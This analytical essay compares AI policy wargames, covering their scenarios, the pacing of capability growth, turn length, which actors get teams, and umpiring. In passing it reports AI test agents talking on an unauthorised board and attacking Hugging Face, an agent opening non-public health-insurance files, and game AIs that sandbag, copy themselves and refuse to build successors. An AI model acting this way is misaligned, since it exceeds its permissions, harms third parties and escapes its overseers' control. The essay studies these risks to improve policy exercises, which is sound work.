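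One of the AIs' goals was to follow rules, which the players took from OpenAI's Model Spec, a real document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. They applied it by putting principles such as human rights first and the system prompt, the instructions an AI's operator gives it before it starts work, second. This ranking mattered during a power struggle at an American AI company, when the outcome depended on who physically controlled the computers and could write the prompt. AIs with different system prompts also came into conflict, even though the same person played them.

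Later in the game, conventional missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's compute. This made Taiwan more important, because its factories produce most of the new supply. For example, if the world has 100 units of compute and Taiwan adds 3 a month, destroying 70 units raises Taiwan's monthly production from 3 to 10 per cent of existing compute. The player pointed out that something similar could happen without a war if a far more efficient kind of AI needed a new type of chip and existing data centres lost most of their value.

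This kind of result justifies playing the game. It follows from arithmetic that anyone can check, and it does not depend on how likely the missile strikes were or how clever the AI's player was. Someone who had thought only about how many data centres a war would destroy might easily have missed it.

### What the players found too coarse

A reader of these reflections objected that one to four AIs was far too few. Much of an AI's purpose comes from its instructions, so copies of the same model can have quite different goals, and the reader therefore expected thousands or millions of separate AIs with equal abilities. Someone defended the game in reply, arguing that compute is highly concentrated. The largest company's AIs all ran on nearly the same instructions, and the five largest AI factions held about 90 per cent of the world's compute, money and access to powerful people. The rest could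 shout warnings or cause trouble, but they had no significant power.

The defence works while a few companies hold most of the compute and keep their best models to themselves. In one phase of this game, the leading AI had nearly half the world's compute and was not available to the public. In another phase, ordinary people had access to the best models. Their AIs did not change the outcome much, but a participant thought they could have if there had been a pause. A single player cannot adequately represent so many small actors, so the game is least reliable about futures in which those actors' choices matter.

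A player of the AI Futures game has also criticized its umpiring. In a comment on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a 2026 post by a game designer, the player wished for accurate responses to inventive strategies, but got whatever the game master had time to improvise. The player had the same complaint about The Endgame, a game for about 40 people, but had possibly learned as much from it. The Endgame lasted an hour and a half, while the player recalled the AI Futures game taking more than six hours.

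The complaint reflects a basic difficulty of free-form play. Players may attempt anything, so nobody can prepare a ruling for every move, and the facilitator's rulings are least considered when a move is most original. An experienced umpire can rely on precedent in an ordinary diplomatic crisis, but there is no precedent for a government cutting an advanced AI off from half its computers. Longer breaks between turns would give the facilitator more time to think, but they would make an exercise that already takes at least an afternoon much longer.

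In The Endgame, three people played a faction called "The AI" without clear instructions, and some of the testers could not tell whether they represented an independent superintelligence or human criminals using powerful AI models. In the AI Futures game, the AI's player knows the character's goals from the start but still has to imagine how something much cleverer than a human would pursue them. Adler assumed that a real superintelligence would have thought of better plans than his.

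The results are also limited by what the human players think to try. When a reader of *AI 2027* suggested strategies that were missing from the scenario, the reply was that they were plausible but had never come up in the team's wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. The games can show that a strategy is worth considering, but even 30 sessions are much weaker evidence that a strategy nobody tried would have failed.

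### How much the starting scenario decides

The most serious objection to the exercise is that it assumes fast AI progress. The rules raise AI abilities at the pace of *AI 2027*, which makes superintelligence close to inevitable unless the players stop development, and most sessions end with it. Someone who expects progress to take decades, or to stall at the level of a very good programmer, will learn little from these sessions about the future they expect.

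The organisers chose to start in April 2027 because it was the last moment in their scenario that felt "anywhere close to a robust prediction". They thought that governments were unlikely to intervene in a major way before a company automated research engineering, and that no company's security was likely to become good enough to keep China out. They also expected the race between developers to tighten. They expected governments to consider extreme moves after April 2027, and such moves are much harder to predict.

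This is a sensible reason to begin a game there, because a game is most useful when the next decisions are hard to forecast. But it does not answer the objection, which is mostly about what happens afterwards. Inference Magazine agreed that developers were on track to build a superhuman coder, but called this only the first hurdle the scenario had to clear. One can accept the opening situation and still doubt that a superhuman coder would lead to superintelligence within months. If developments after April 2027 are so uncertain, the organisers should vary the speed of AI progress, among other things.

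The AI Futures Project has moved its dates later. The Montréal session starts in January 2028, with an AI that works like a remote employee and matches human experts at a growing range of tasks. In the project's new scenario, *AI 2040*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did not act. The later dates give real governments more time to prepare, but the final stretch of AI progress may be as fast as before, so players would face much the same rush. "Optimal China" began about nine months before superintelligence, and the original game begins about eight months before the end of 2027.

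The larger change is that players can agree to slow progress. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China delay superintelligence by ten years. The scenario is subtitled *Plan A* because it describes what the project thinks governments should do, and the first of the two games above used a similar plan. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, explains how the agreement would work. Each country would regulate its own companies, and everyone could check what the others were doing. About 99 per cent of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. Monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

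The plan also has to work if the deal breaks down. Each side might hold a switch that disables the other's new data centres. Or the two powers might build them in third countries, the Americans in Mongolia and the Chinese in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed. Either arrangement is meant to stop both sides from cheating and keeping the compute they acquired under the agreement.

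These provisions address the weakness that ruined the treaty in the Intelligence Rising playthrough, which had no arbiter and left companies outside it free to continue. But how well a game tests them depends on the umpire's judgement. The project believes that a covert programme on smuggled chips could not keep up. A facilitator who shares this belief will rule that secret cheating fails, and the pause will hold. Commenters on *AI 2040* disputed this. One argued that researchers might discover a method so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, and that Plan A does too little to stop such ideas from spreading. Another asked how a deal would hold if both governments knew of such a method and could use it in secret. The provisions would face a harder test if this discovery arrived as an inject halfway through the pause than if compute stayed decisive.

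Semafor reported in 2026 that the project was campaigning for the two powers to cooperate on a temporary pause, and that people who want faster AI development had criticised the idea. The campaign gives the organisers a stake in how a Plan A game ends, but they are fairly open to challenge. They pay $100 for an error found in their work and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, and they have encouraged players to write their own variants of the game. The most useful variant would keep the April 2027 opening but let progress to superintelligence take five years, to test whether haste is the main reason governments cede power to the leading company.

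### The planned online version

In 2025, the project began looking for a developer to turn the exercise into an online game. The advertisement, *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, sets an eventual goal of millions of players. Language models could play the other characters, so a session would need no facilitator. The team expected the online version to look and feel very different from the tabletop game but convey similar content. The team wanted someone who could build the whole game, was interested in game design, and understood the risks of AGI.

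The replies show that much was still undecided. One person urged the team to allow for several human players from the outset, because a design for one player and many language models would be hard to change later. Another group had already been working on its own single-player exercise. A would-be developer asked how the original worked, since the published summary had little about the mechanics. A programmer has to write down rules that a facilitator can leave unwritten, such as how quickly AI improves, what effect compute has and how often misaligned goals occur. Publishing those rules would let critics of the fast scenario change the numbers and rerun the game.

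An online version with language models in the other roles would also lose the surprises that human players create. At the table, the President's player can be unexpectedly stubborn, frightened or badly informed, and the AI's player has to respond. A million online games would produce plenty of data, but much of it would describe how one company's model behaves when told to act as a president.

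## How the exercises represent fast capability growth

Critics of Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures exercise mainly object that AI improves too fast in them. One could object that AI improves too slowly in RAND's exercises, because it improves only where the prepared scenario requires it. The pace of a game depends on when its scenario begins, how much game time each turn covers, and whether AI improves during play.

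| Exercise | Horizon of the scenario | Game time per turn | Turns | Does capability change during play? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLEX II (1960) | Begins 1 year ahead | Irregular, with a jump of 30 days before the last move | 4 | No |
| Robot Insurgency (2025) | Begins roughly 6 to 12 months ahead | 1 week | 2 | Only as the scenario states |
| Ottawa workshop (2025) | Almost 5 years ahead | None | None | No, but it differs between the futures |
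| Intelligence Rising, early free-form games | Runs for 4 to 16 years | 1 or 2 years | 4 to 8 | Yes, as the facilitator decides |
| Intelligence Rising, later version | Runs for about a decade | 2 years | 4 to 6 | Yes, through players' research and dice |
| AI Futures exercise (2025) | Begins about 2 years ahead | 2 months in Adler's session | About 4 to reach the end of 2027 | Yes, in every turn |

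Smith and colleagues began running Robot Insurgency in spring 2025 and set its crisis in late 2025 or early 2026, which is sooner than the 12 to 18 months ahead that RAND usually uses. In the FlowGPT exercises, Shamir and colleagues changed the technology once, by introducing an open-weight rival in the second turn.

### Two instructions about technology

According to Bloomfield, the background paper for POLEX II described military technology as still changing, but not enough to have significantly altered the two powers' relative positions. RAND's organisers tell players to assume that, unless the scenario states a specific change, technology and world politics have not changed significantly and known vulnerabilities are comparable to today's.

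RAND's instruction resembles Bloomfield's but makes a stronger assumption, because it is about the technology itself. Bloomfield's concerned the balance between two countries, so both could have built much better missiles during the year without contradicting it. RAND's instruction also fits poorly with its reason for choosing a near date, which was that AI is improving so quickly that people want to know what a crisis might look like soon. If AI improves that quickly, 18 months is long enough for it to change more than the attacker.

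In Robot Insurgency, the stated exception covers only the rogue AI agents, and the officials trying to stop them have the tools of 2025. Nobody tells the committee whether its cyber defenders also have much better AI now, or whether electricity companies let AI agents run more of their control rooms. Better AI for the defenders would help the committee, while more AI control of the grid would probably hurt it. The groups' doubts about tracing the attack fast enough may be justified, since governments are often slow to adopt new tools, but the exercise assumed the government had adopted none.

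### What the newest measurements imply

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives models a large set of tasks that people have also done and records how long the people took. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

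METR's original chart showed the time horizon of leading models doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, the horizon grows eightfold in a year.

| Interval | Where it occurs in the exercises | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Between the turns of Robot Insurgency | 1.04 times |
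| 2 months | One turn in Adler's session | 1.4 times |
| 12 months | Near end of RAND's usual range | 8 times |
| 18 months | Far end of RAND's usual range | 23 times |
| 2 years | One round of Intelligence Rising | 64 times |

RAND is therefore right to keep AI capability constant between its two turns, because 4 per cent growth is too little for anyone to notice. But its players ignore the growth between the date of the session and the date of the crisis. That growth is a factor of about 3 to 8 for Robot Insurgency and 23 for a scenario set 18 months ahead.

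Over ten years, the formula gives roughly billionfold growth, which would lengthen a one-hour task to more than 100,000 years. Nobody knows what such a task would be, so a designer who wants to cover a decade needs another scale, such as the four levels of technology in Intelligence Rising.

In November 2026, ErnestScribbler, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, tested the four-month figure by recalculating METR's trend to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Some tasks had only a few human attempts, and METR had estimated the time for tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation (ErnestScribbler, 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*). The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error as large as the normal differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would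 not affect the doubling time, because it would multiply every horizon by the same number. The doubling time would be wrong, however, if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check. For an exercise set 18 months ahead, a 10 per cent error in the doubling time means the horizon could grow by between 17 and 32 times.

There is much more disagreement about which kinds of work the trend describes. METR's newest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also says that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to the set. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design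 new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This gap is one reason some forecasters expect slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that tests of AI favour clear-cut tasks because a machine must be able to mark the answers, while real research is messier. He cites OpenAI data on the tasks its own staff give to AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the length of these tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. This evidence is valuable because it comes from real work, but it covers only four months at one company. Naam makes little use of data from Anthropic, which he says has not released enough detail.

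METR's investigators spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they found, however, that scores on an index of tests had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but was very unsure of the figure. These findings call for caution because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

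The two findings are compatible if AI is improving quickly at work that a machine can check and more slowly at everything else. For an exercise designer, the choice of growth rate matters far more than the statistical error. Over 18 months, a doubling time of eight months would produce growth of about 5 times, compared with 512 times for a doubling time of two months.

The difference between kinds of work also affects which parts of a scenario should change most. An AI agent that tries to break into a network soon learns whether it has succeeded, so this skill may well follow the faster trend. Advising a President on how Beijing will react to an accusation takes judgement, and the advice can't be checked quickly. A crisis set 18 months ahead might therefore include AI attackers that are much better than today's and AI advisers that are only a little better.

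### Why a time horizon is not national power

An eightfold increase in the time horizon of a country's AI does not make that AI eight times as able, let alone make the country eight times as strong. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily each time the human time was multiplied by the same factor. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

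Another limit of the time horizon measure is its 50 per cent success rate. An army that needed an AI to complete five independent tasks in a row, each as long as its time horizon, would succeed about 3 per cent of the time. The measure also describes a single model, while a country's power depends mostly on how many copies it can run, whether its agencies know how to use them, and what forces, industries and allies it has. In the AI Futures exercise, China's stolen copy has the same time horizon as the American original, but that does not give China the same amount of compute to run it on.

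Fast growth can leave the balance between two countries unchanged. If both follow the four-month trend and one is three months behind, the leader's horizon is 1.7 times the follower's at the start and still 1.7 times as long 18 months later, when both have grown 23-fold. Bloomfield's assumption about relative positions would then hold, but RAND's assumption about technology would be badly wrong. For a designer who cares mostly about the balance of power, differences in growth between the teams therefore matter more than the growth rate itself.

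### How long a turn can be

When one side progresses faster than the other, the length of a turn determines how often the slower side can respond. Suppose a project has a three-month lead, meaning its rival would need three months at its own pace to reach the project's current position. Suppose the project also works twice as fast, perhaps because its AI does more of the research. In each month of game time, the rival completes one month's work and the project completes two, so the lead grows by a month.

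If the organisers use one six-month turn, the lead grows from three months to nine before the rival can respond. If they use three two-month turns, the rival sees the lead reach five months, then seven, and can change its plans both times before it reaches nine. For instance, the rival might steal the leader's model after two months and draw level. If the speeds stayed the same, the leader would then finish the half-year only four months ahead. In a single two-year turn without a theft, the lead would grow from three months to 27.

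Jones's rule that umpires should not skip a moment when a team would want to change course sets a rough limit on the length of a turn. If a team would reconsider whenever the lead had changed by *d* months, and the leader works *s* times as fast as the rival, a turn should last no more than *d*/(*s* − 1) months. If a team would reconsider after a two-month change and the leader works twice as fast as the rival, the limit is two months. If the leader speeds up to three times the rival's speed, the limit falls to one month. A turn length that suits the start of a game about accelerating AI can therefore be too long by the end.

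During a long turn, the rival can protect itself by writing contingent moves, such as an order to steal the model if the lead reaches five months. This works if the rival has foreseen the danger and can tell when it has arrived. A secret project makes both difficult. Players under time pressure may also neglect such plans, as the teams in POLEX II did.

Teams also don't always respond at their first opportunity. Bloomfield noticed that his teams took about two moves to respond actively to something new that the umpires introduced. At that pace, a team that first noticed the widening lead after two months would not act on it until the turn that began in the fourth month. This delay is a greater problem in an exercise with only two turns. The officials in the FlowGPT exercises first encountered the open-weight model in the last turn, so the organisers could record their first reactions but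 not what they would have done after getting used to it.

### Remedies and their costs

Having each turn cover less simulated time is the obvious remedy, but the exercise then takes longer to play. Covering a decade in two-month turns would take 60 turns, or 30 hours of play at half an hour per turn. In Jones's format, where a full cycle takes six to eight hours, dividing one six-month turn into three would add at least 12 hours. Organisers can save time by allowing less playing time per turn, as in Munich, but players then have only minutes to think about a technology they do not know well.

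A better use of the time is to vary the interval, as Jones allows. Umpires can then skip a year in which little changes and slow down when one side begins to pull ahead. However, umpires must be able to recognise that moment, and players may guess from the slower pace that something important is about to happen.

Umpires can also return to an earlier point in the game, as the referees in RAND's political games could. Bloomfield generally preferred continuous play, but saw no objection to replaying a move with a different strategy. If a six-month turn had left the rival nine months behind, the umpires could return to the second month and ask what the rival would have done on learning of the five-month lead. The players would know how the first version ended, which would make the replay less realistic, but comparing the two versions would show how much the long turn had affected the outcome.

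Another remedy is a capability track, a prepared schedule of what AI can do at each date. The AI Futures exercise has one, based on *AI 2027*. With a track, the facilitator does not have to invent technical progress during play, and everyone starts from the same assumptions. The main drawback, which the AI Futures exercise shares, is that the designers commit the whole game to one disputed forecast. They can reduce this drawback by giving groups tracks that run at different speeds, or by using separate tracks for work that a machine can check and work that needs judgement.

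New capabilities also give players more to think about. Avin and colleagues found that the rapid growth of options in Intelligence Rising could overwhelm them. The later version of the game has a simpler technology tree. In RAND's short sessions, participants could probably absorb a few changes in AI capabilities, but not a new list of them every turn.

With a fixed track like the one in Adler's session, a company that gave up research would not improve safety. Intelligence Rising avoids this problem by making growth depend on players' choices, and Avin and colleagues write that they made AI talent scarce in the game to study competition for the inputs to AI research. METR's review of Anthropic suggests another link that a game could include, which is that a company that uses its best AI for research may progress faster than one that sells access to it or keeps it switched off.

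Calculating progress from players' resources requires rules for how money, researchers, compute and AI labour produce it. Experts disagree about these relationships as much as they do about dates, so the designers would still have to take a side, and players would find their assumptions harder to see than a printed schedule. Someone also has to track the resources and progress, which is manageable in a four-hour game with a technology tree but would dominate a two-hour meeting of the Principals Committee.

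Holding technology still avoids all these problems, and the case for it is stronger than it looks from the growth figures. Players can reason about a world they know. A Treasury official can say what would happen if today's payment systems failed, but has no special knowledge of systems in an imagined future. The two-year limit that Jones recommended serves the same purpose. The organisers can also check whether something a group asks for, such as a list of vulnerable power stations, already exists, which they could not do for a fictional government with fictional tools. Much of the world also changes slowly, and most water plants, laws and chains of command will be the same in 18 months, however much AI improves.

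These arguments support keeping institutions and infrastructure unchanged. They are weaker for the software that attackers and defenders use, which could change a lot in the same period. RAND's instruction already allows the scenario to state exceptions, so the expert who briefs the committee in turn 1 could spend a few minutes on what AI can now do for attackers, the government and the companies that run critical systems. RAND could give this briefing to only half its groups. If both halves asked for the same capabilities and playbooks, keeping the world familiar would have been a harmless simplification.

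## Which actors get a team: governments, companies and AI systems

Only actors with a player can react to AI progress in their own interest during a game. Organisers decide what other actors do, either live through an umpire or beforehand in the scenario, and leave some actors out altogether.

| Exercise | Participants play | Organisers supply | Barely present or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLEX II | The American and Soviet leaderships | Other countries | The people of the country in revolt |
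| Robot Insurgency | One American committee | Rogue agents, intelligence reports, staff advice | The company that built the agents |
| FlowGPT exercises | One Cabinet in each session | The developer, the criminals, the open-weight model | Foreign companies that run models on their own servers |
| Intelligence Rising | Two governments and two companies | Other companies, elections, the safety of finished systems | AI systems with goals of their own |
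| AI Futures exercise | Governments, a leading company, the safety community, an AI | The rest of the world | Small companies and ordinary users' AIs |

### What an actor loses without a team

According to Jones, the actions of the actors that Control plays need only be plausible and useful for studying the problem, the same standard that applies to Control's other rulings. Control may even make a third party behave in an unexpected and troublesome way if this serves the purpose of the game.

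These rules are sensible for umpires, but they make the company compliant. It can refuse a minister's request only if the umpires want it to. It has no revenue to protect, no staff who might resign, and no reason to hide anything unless the scenario requires it. The company can still surprise the government's players, but only in ways the organisers have chosen.

When companies have their own team, players rather than the facilitator decide how companies respond to governments. In Intelligence Rising, American government teams often asked the technology companies to develop autonomous weapons. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the company players argued among themselves and sometimes refused, but in quite a few games they agreed in exchange for resources or favourable policies. When the government and the companies formed a partnership late in the game, the companies often kept the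 final decision on whether to deploy the most advanced AI, while the government kept its armed forces to protect the companies. A facilitator could have invented any of these bargains, but they would then have shown only what the facilitator thinks of technology companies.

Having no player represent the developer also affects how information reaches the other players. The officials in the FlowGPT exercises suspected that the developer's risk assessment might be biased. If a player had represented the developer and held a bad test result that nobody else had seen, the officials would have had to get the truth from someone with a reason to withhold it.

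Leaving an actor out does less harm if it cannot affect the decisions under study. When Intelligence Rising was still free-form, its designers tried adding other teams, but those that neither did advanced AI research nor directly governed it had few actions available and rarely changed the outcome. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this helps explain why a game with so few teams can still produce plausible stories, though they think a larger wargame with many more actors would be wise where possible. But the result partly reflects the game's subject, since a team with no researchers has little to do in a race to build advanced AI. In a game about the supply of chips, a Dutch team that could stop the export of chipmaking machines might matter a great deal.

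The choice of actors depends on what the exercise is meant to explore, as an adaptation of the AI Futures exercise shows. Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals Wargame* describes how the organisers first ran the original exercise unchanged to learn the mechanics, then wrote a new scenario about animal welfare. At a later session in Warsaw, participants took roles that matched their expertise, including governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, animal advocates, funders and the media. They negotiated in character over four rounds and three hours. Meat producers would be minor actors in a scenario about a race to superintelligence, but they had a role here because the group wanted to explore what AI might mean for farm animals.

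### Companies as teams

The crisis game format was made for superpower confrontations, but it can also represent companies. By 1985, Jones had recorded free-form games among industries, environmentalists and government regulators, and others between the parties to a lawsuit. One subject was the construction of a potentially hazardous industrial plant in an urban area, with its social, legal and political consequences. His conditions for a suitable problem do not require the actors to be states. The actors must be in conflict, someone must already know something about their nature and norms, and they should be able to compete in several arenas at once. AI developers meet these conditions, since they compete for customers, researchers and computing power while they lobby governments.

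Leaving companies out is therefore a design choice, and several modern games include them. Examples are Intelligence Rising, the AI Futures exercise and *No Man's Land*, a game from the venture capital firm Lux Capital that puts eight players in leading roles at American AI companies, in politics and in defence.

RAND has good reasons not to include a full company team, since its questions are about the US government and the team would need its own room, briefing and time to decide. A single company player would require much less. RAND could give that player a page of facts that the committee does not have and let the committee question the player for ten minutes each turn. The player might hold back a fact to protect the company, and the committee would have to notice.

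Designers who include companies must choose among them, because two governments and two companies already fill the four teams that Jones considered the practical maximum. Intelligence Rising included Microsoft mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and the game's designers assumed that the partnership would last. One team thus represented two organisations whose interests could diverge. Start-ups appeared only as external shocks.

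The AI Futures Project has had to revise a similar assumption. In *AI 2027*, a company called OpenBrain dominates the American industry. The project's later *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and gives OpenBrain two rivals that are only one month behind. If all three work at the same speed, OpenBrain loses its lead by stopping for a month. Players create this pressure to keep going themselves when there are two or three company teams, whereas the facilitator has to supply it in a game with only one.

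Jones wanted to keep personality out of scenarios, which is also a problem with company teams, especially when a founder dominates the company. The Munich session listed Sam Altman and Elon Musk among its roles. But Jones did not object to a leader's name if the state was clearly the subject, as in "Cuba under Castro". A designer can likewise make the company the subject by describing its finances, contracts and obligations, and leaving the chief executive's temperament to the player.

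Players at one table also share information more freely than the departments of a large company do. The Montréal version of the AI Futures exercise partly deals with this by making the company's leadership and its safety team separate roles. It would also help to use a procedure Jones describes, in which a team works out a course of action and, about halfway through the move period, a senior player arrives, hears a briefing, and approves, changes or replaces the plan. Jones recommended it to save important people's time, but in an AI company it would also force the staff to decide how much bad news to put in the briefing. He found that advisory subteams develop especially strong biases when they are shut out of the main team's debates, so a safety team in another room would probably see the situation quite differently from its chief executive.

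Other players may not take companies seriously even when the company team is good. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players often rejected the idea that a single company could become rich enough to determine the future. The facilitators thought this might be a sound judgement about markets or a failure of imagination, and pointed to the East India Company's power in the eighteenth century.

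### A person playing an AI

AI systems fit the format less easily than governments and companies, because Jones wanted actors to be somewhat predictable. A player representing a system far more capable than any that exists has to make up most of its behavior, without the long record that a government or company would provide.

When a person plays the AI, the other participants are responding to that one person's idea of an AI. The player gets tired, wants to win, and can think about only one thing at a time. The player's plans are also likely to be too simple, as Adler admitted his were. Participants may remember a vivid performance as if it were a forecast, although another player with the same instructions might have done the opposite.

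Instead of giving the AI a team, organisers can treat it as equipment. Jones lets the umpires rule that an organisation carried out its orders very badly if this is useful to the game, and the same rule can cover an AI that writes faulty code or misreads an instruction.

The rule works less well for an AI that pursues its own aims, because Control may not give orders to a team's forces. If Control announces that a company's model has copied itself to another data centre, the company's players can fairly complain that Control has made a move for them. Control then also has to rule on whether the company's countermeasures succeed, which makes it both the company's opponent and its judge. Giving the AI its own player separates these roles, because the player decides what the AI attempts and Control decides whether it works.

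A human player can also do things the organisers would not have thought of. In one session of the AI Futures exercise, all the AIs were misaligned and refused to build much more capable successors because they did not expect to be able to control them. In another story that circulates among participants, the Western AI was aligned, but nobody else knew. Whenever its owners tried to find out what it could do, it announced that it was sandbagging, or deliberately hiding its abilities. The other Western players were horrified and assumed it was hostile. Its player explained afterwards that the AI had been trying to smooth the transition to a world with AGI.

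Neither story is evidence of what a real AI would do. The second, if accurate, is evidence about people, because the players mistook an honest and well-meaning AI for an enemy. Having a human play the AI is most useful for studying how governments and companies treat a system whose goals they cannot see. Because the AI's goals are fixed before play, participants can use the debrief to compare the AI's actions with its instructions and argue about whether the player was faithful to them.

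RAND kept its rogue agents silent. This suits questions such as which power stations to disconnect, which a committee can answer without talking to an AI. But according to Smith and colleagues, the participants' recommendations also depended on guesses about the agents' goals, which the exercise gave them no way to test.

### Many copies at once

When one player represents an AI, all its copies tend to act with one mind, which can be misleading. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that the test had involved about 1,200 agents. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack and some 500 did not. A single player could hardly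 have represented both groups or the messages between them.

The rules need to account for whether copies of an AI system decide independently or alike, because this changes the risk to the company running them. Suppose that a company runs 1,200 copies, and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of attempting something forbidden. If the copies decide independently, there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one makes the attempt, and usually only a few do. If they all decide alike, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that all 1,200 make the attempt, and otherwise none does. The average number of attempts is 1.2 in both cases, but the company faces frequent small incidents if the copies decide independently and a very rare catastrophe if they decide alike.

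If the facilitator rolls once for the values of a single AI, all its copies are treated as deciding alike. Real copies would probably fall somewhere between deciding alike and deciding independently, because they share their training but receive different instructions and may influence one another. A facilitator could represent this by rolling for the number of copies that break the rules. The AI's player would control only those, and the rest would keep working for the company. Organisers with more people could instead give several players the same goals, seat them apart and let them exchange only short notes.

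Language models could play hundreds of copies of a game. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a research project on humans and conversational AI by the CIA and In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies. Replacing players with software is an old idea. Jones describes a RAND system that automated both the umpires' projections and the playing teams, so an analyst could change an assumption and run the game again. He thought this was enormously more efficient, but the system could handle only the conflicts its models covered, and the analyst then had to explain the results to people who had not taken part in the game.

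Language models would be less restricted in subject and might reproduce some habits of real AI agents that a human would never think of. However, a model told to play a rogue AI is also acting a part, and may draw on the same fiction as a human player. Organisers would learn more by giving copies of the model an ordinary task and watching whether any of them stray from it.

### Who knew what in 2026

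The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, a week also passes between the first meeting and the news that AI agents were responsible. The fictional committee hears this from the expert who briefs it, whereas the real discovery came from the company that had been running the agents. A real committee that relied only on its intelligence agencies might have been asking the wrong people. Some of RAND's participants made a related point when they said the government would need information about the AI's behaviour from the owners and operators of the affected networks.

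Another incident took much longer to discover. In June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not learn of this until August, and it told the Australian government on 10 September.

Most casts cannot reproduce this sequence. In the RAND and FlowGPT exercises, officials start from a briefing. In Intelligence Rising, the teams choose what their AI projects do, so a company cannot discover months later that its own system has broken into a government portal. The AI Futures exercise has the right roles. The AI's player could give the facilitator a secret move, and the company's players could learn of it a turn later and then decide when to call the government. With two-month turns, the company would learn in August of a break-in that happened in June.

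RAND could make a similar change without adding a team. The briefing in turn 1 could include a letter from a company that has known about the problem for a month. The committee would have to decide how far to trust a company whose help it needs. Jones already requires umpires to know which sources would have a piece of information and when. If a committee asks its intelligence staff what an AI agent has been doing on a company's servers, the staff may often, realistically, have to answer that only the company knows.

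These are only two incidents, both at the same company, which eventually discovered them. A designer cannot infer from them how long such delays usually last or how many incidents nobody discovers, but they do show that a delay of weeks is realistic enough to put in a scenario.

Companies also acted without government orders in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had called the early pauses in their games "perhaps less realistic". That now looks too pessimistic, at least for short pauses. The announcements do not contradict their finding that no team delayed its final deployment, because neither company was close to the end of a race.

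A two-week pause would make little difference in many games. It is about 2 per cent of a round in Intelligence Rising and about a quarter of a two-month turn in the AI Futures exercise. But for a company with a one-month lead over equally fast rivals, two weeks is half the lead. A designer who wants players to decide whether to pause under that pressure needs turns of a few weeks and at least two company teams, so that one can keep training while the other stops. The government team would then have to decide whether to ask the second company to stop too, probably before it knew why the first one had.

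## Who decides what happens, and what the findings can support

Someone has to decide whether a bluff works, a theft succeeds or an AI escapes, whichever actors have players. Cold War umpires could ask people with relevant experience, such as the three officers in POLEX II who were ready to estimate the course of any fighting. The facilitator of an AGI game may have to rule on whether a company would notice that its model was hiding its abilities, or how much a million AI workers would speed up research, though nobody in the room has seen either happen.

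The contrast is one of degree. In 1960 nobody had seen two nuclear powers fight, and POLEX II ended before its umpires had to describe such a war. Umpires in games about a race to AGI can find people who know how Congress works or what an export ban does to a chipmaker. But far more of the rulings in these games depend on events nobody has seen. As Smith and colleagues point out, AGI is still hypothetical and has no agreed definition, so two umpires could disagree about whether a team has built it.

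Jones wanted outcomes that players would find plausible, and advised umpires to listen for the possibilities players raised in debate. When the players are experienced diplomats, this method draws on what they know about governments. In an AGI game, the players and the umpire may have read the same forecasts. Players who have just read *AI 2027* will probably accept a ruling that superintelligence arrives within months, but their acceptance is not evidence that the ruling is right.

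Umpires therefore strongly influence the results. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) applies wargaming practice to AI systems that grade other AI systems. It cites Stephen Downes-Martin, a specialist in the validity of wargames, who calls the umpire "the dominant player" and wants analysts to study umpires' behaviour as they study the players'. Analysts can only do this if organisers record the reasons for each ruling.

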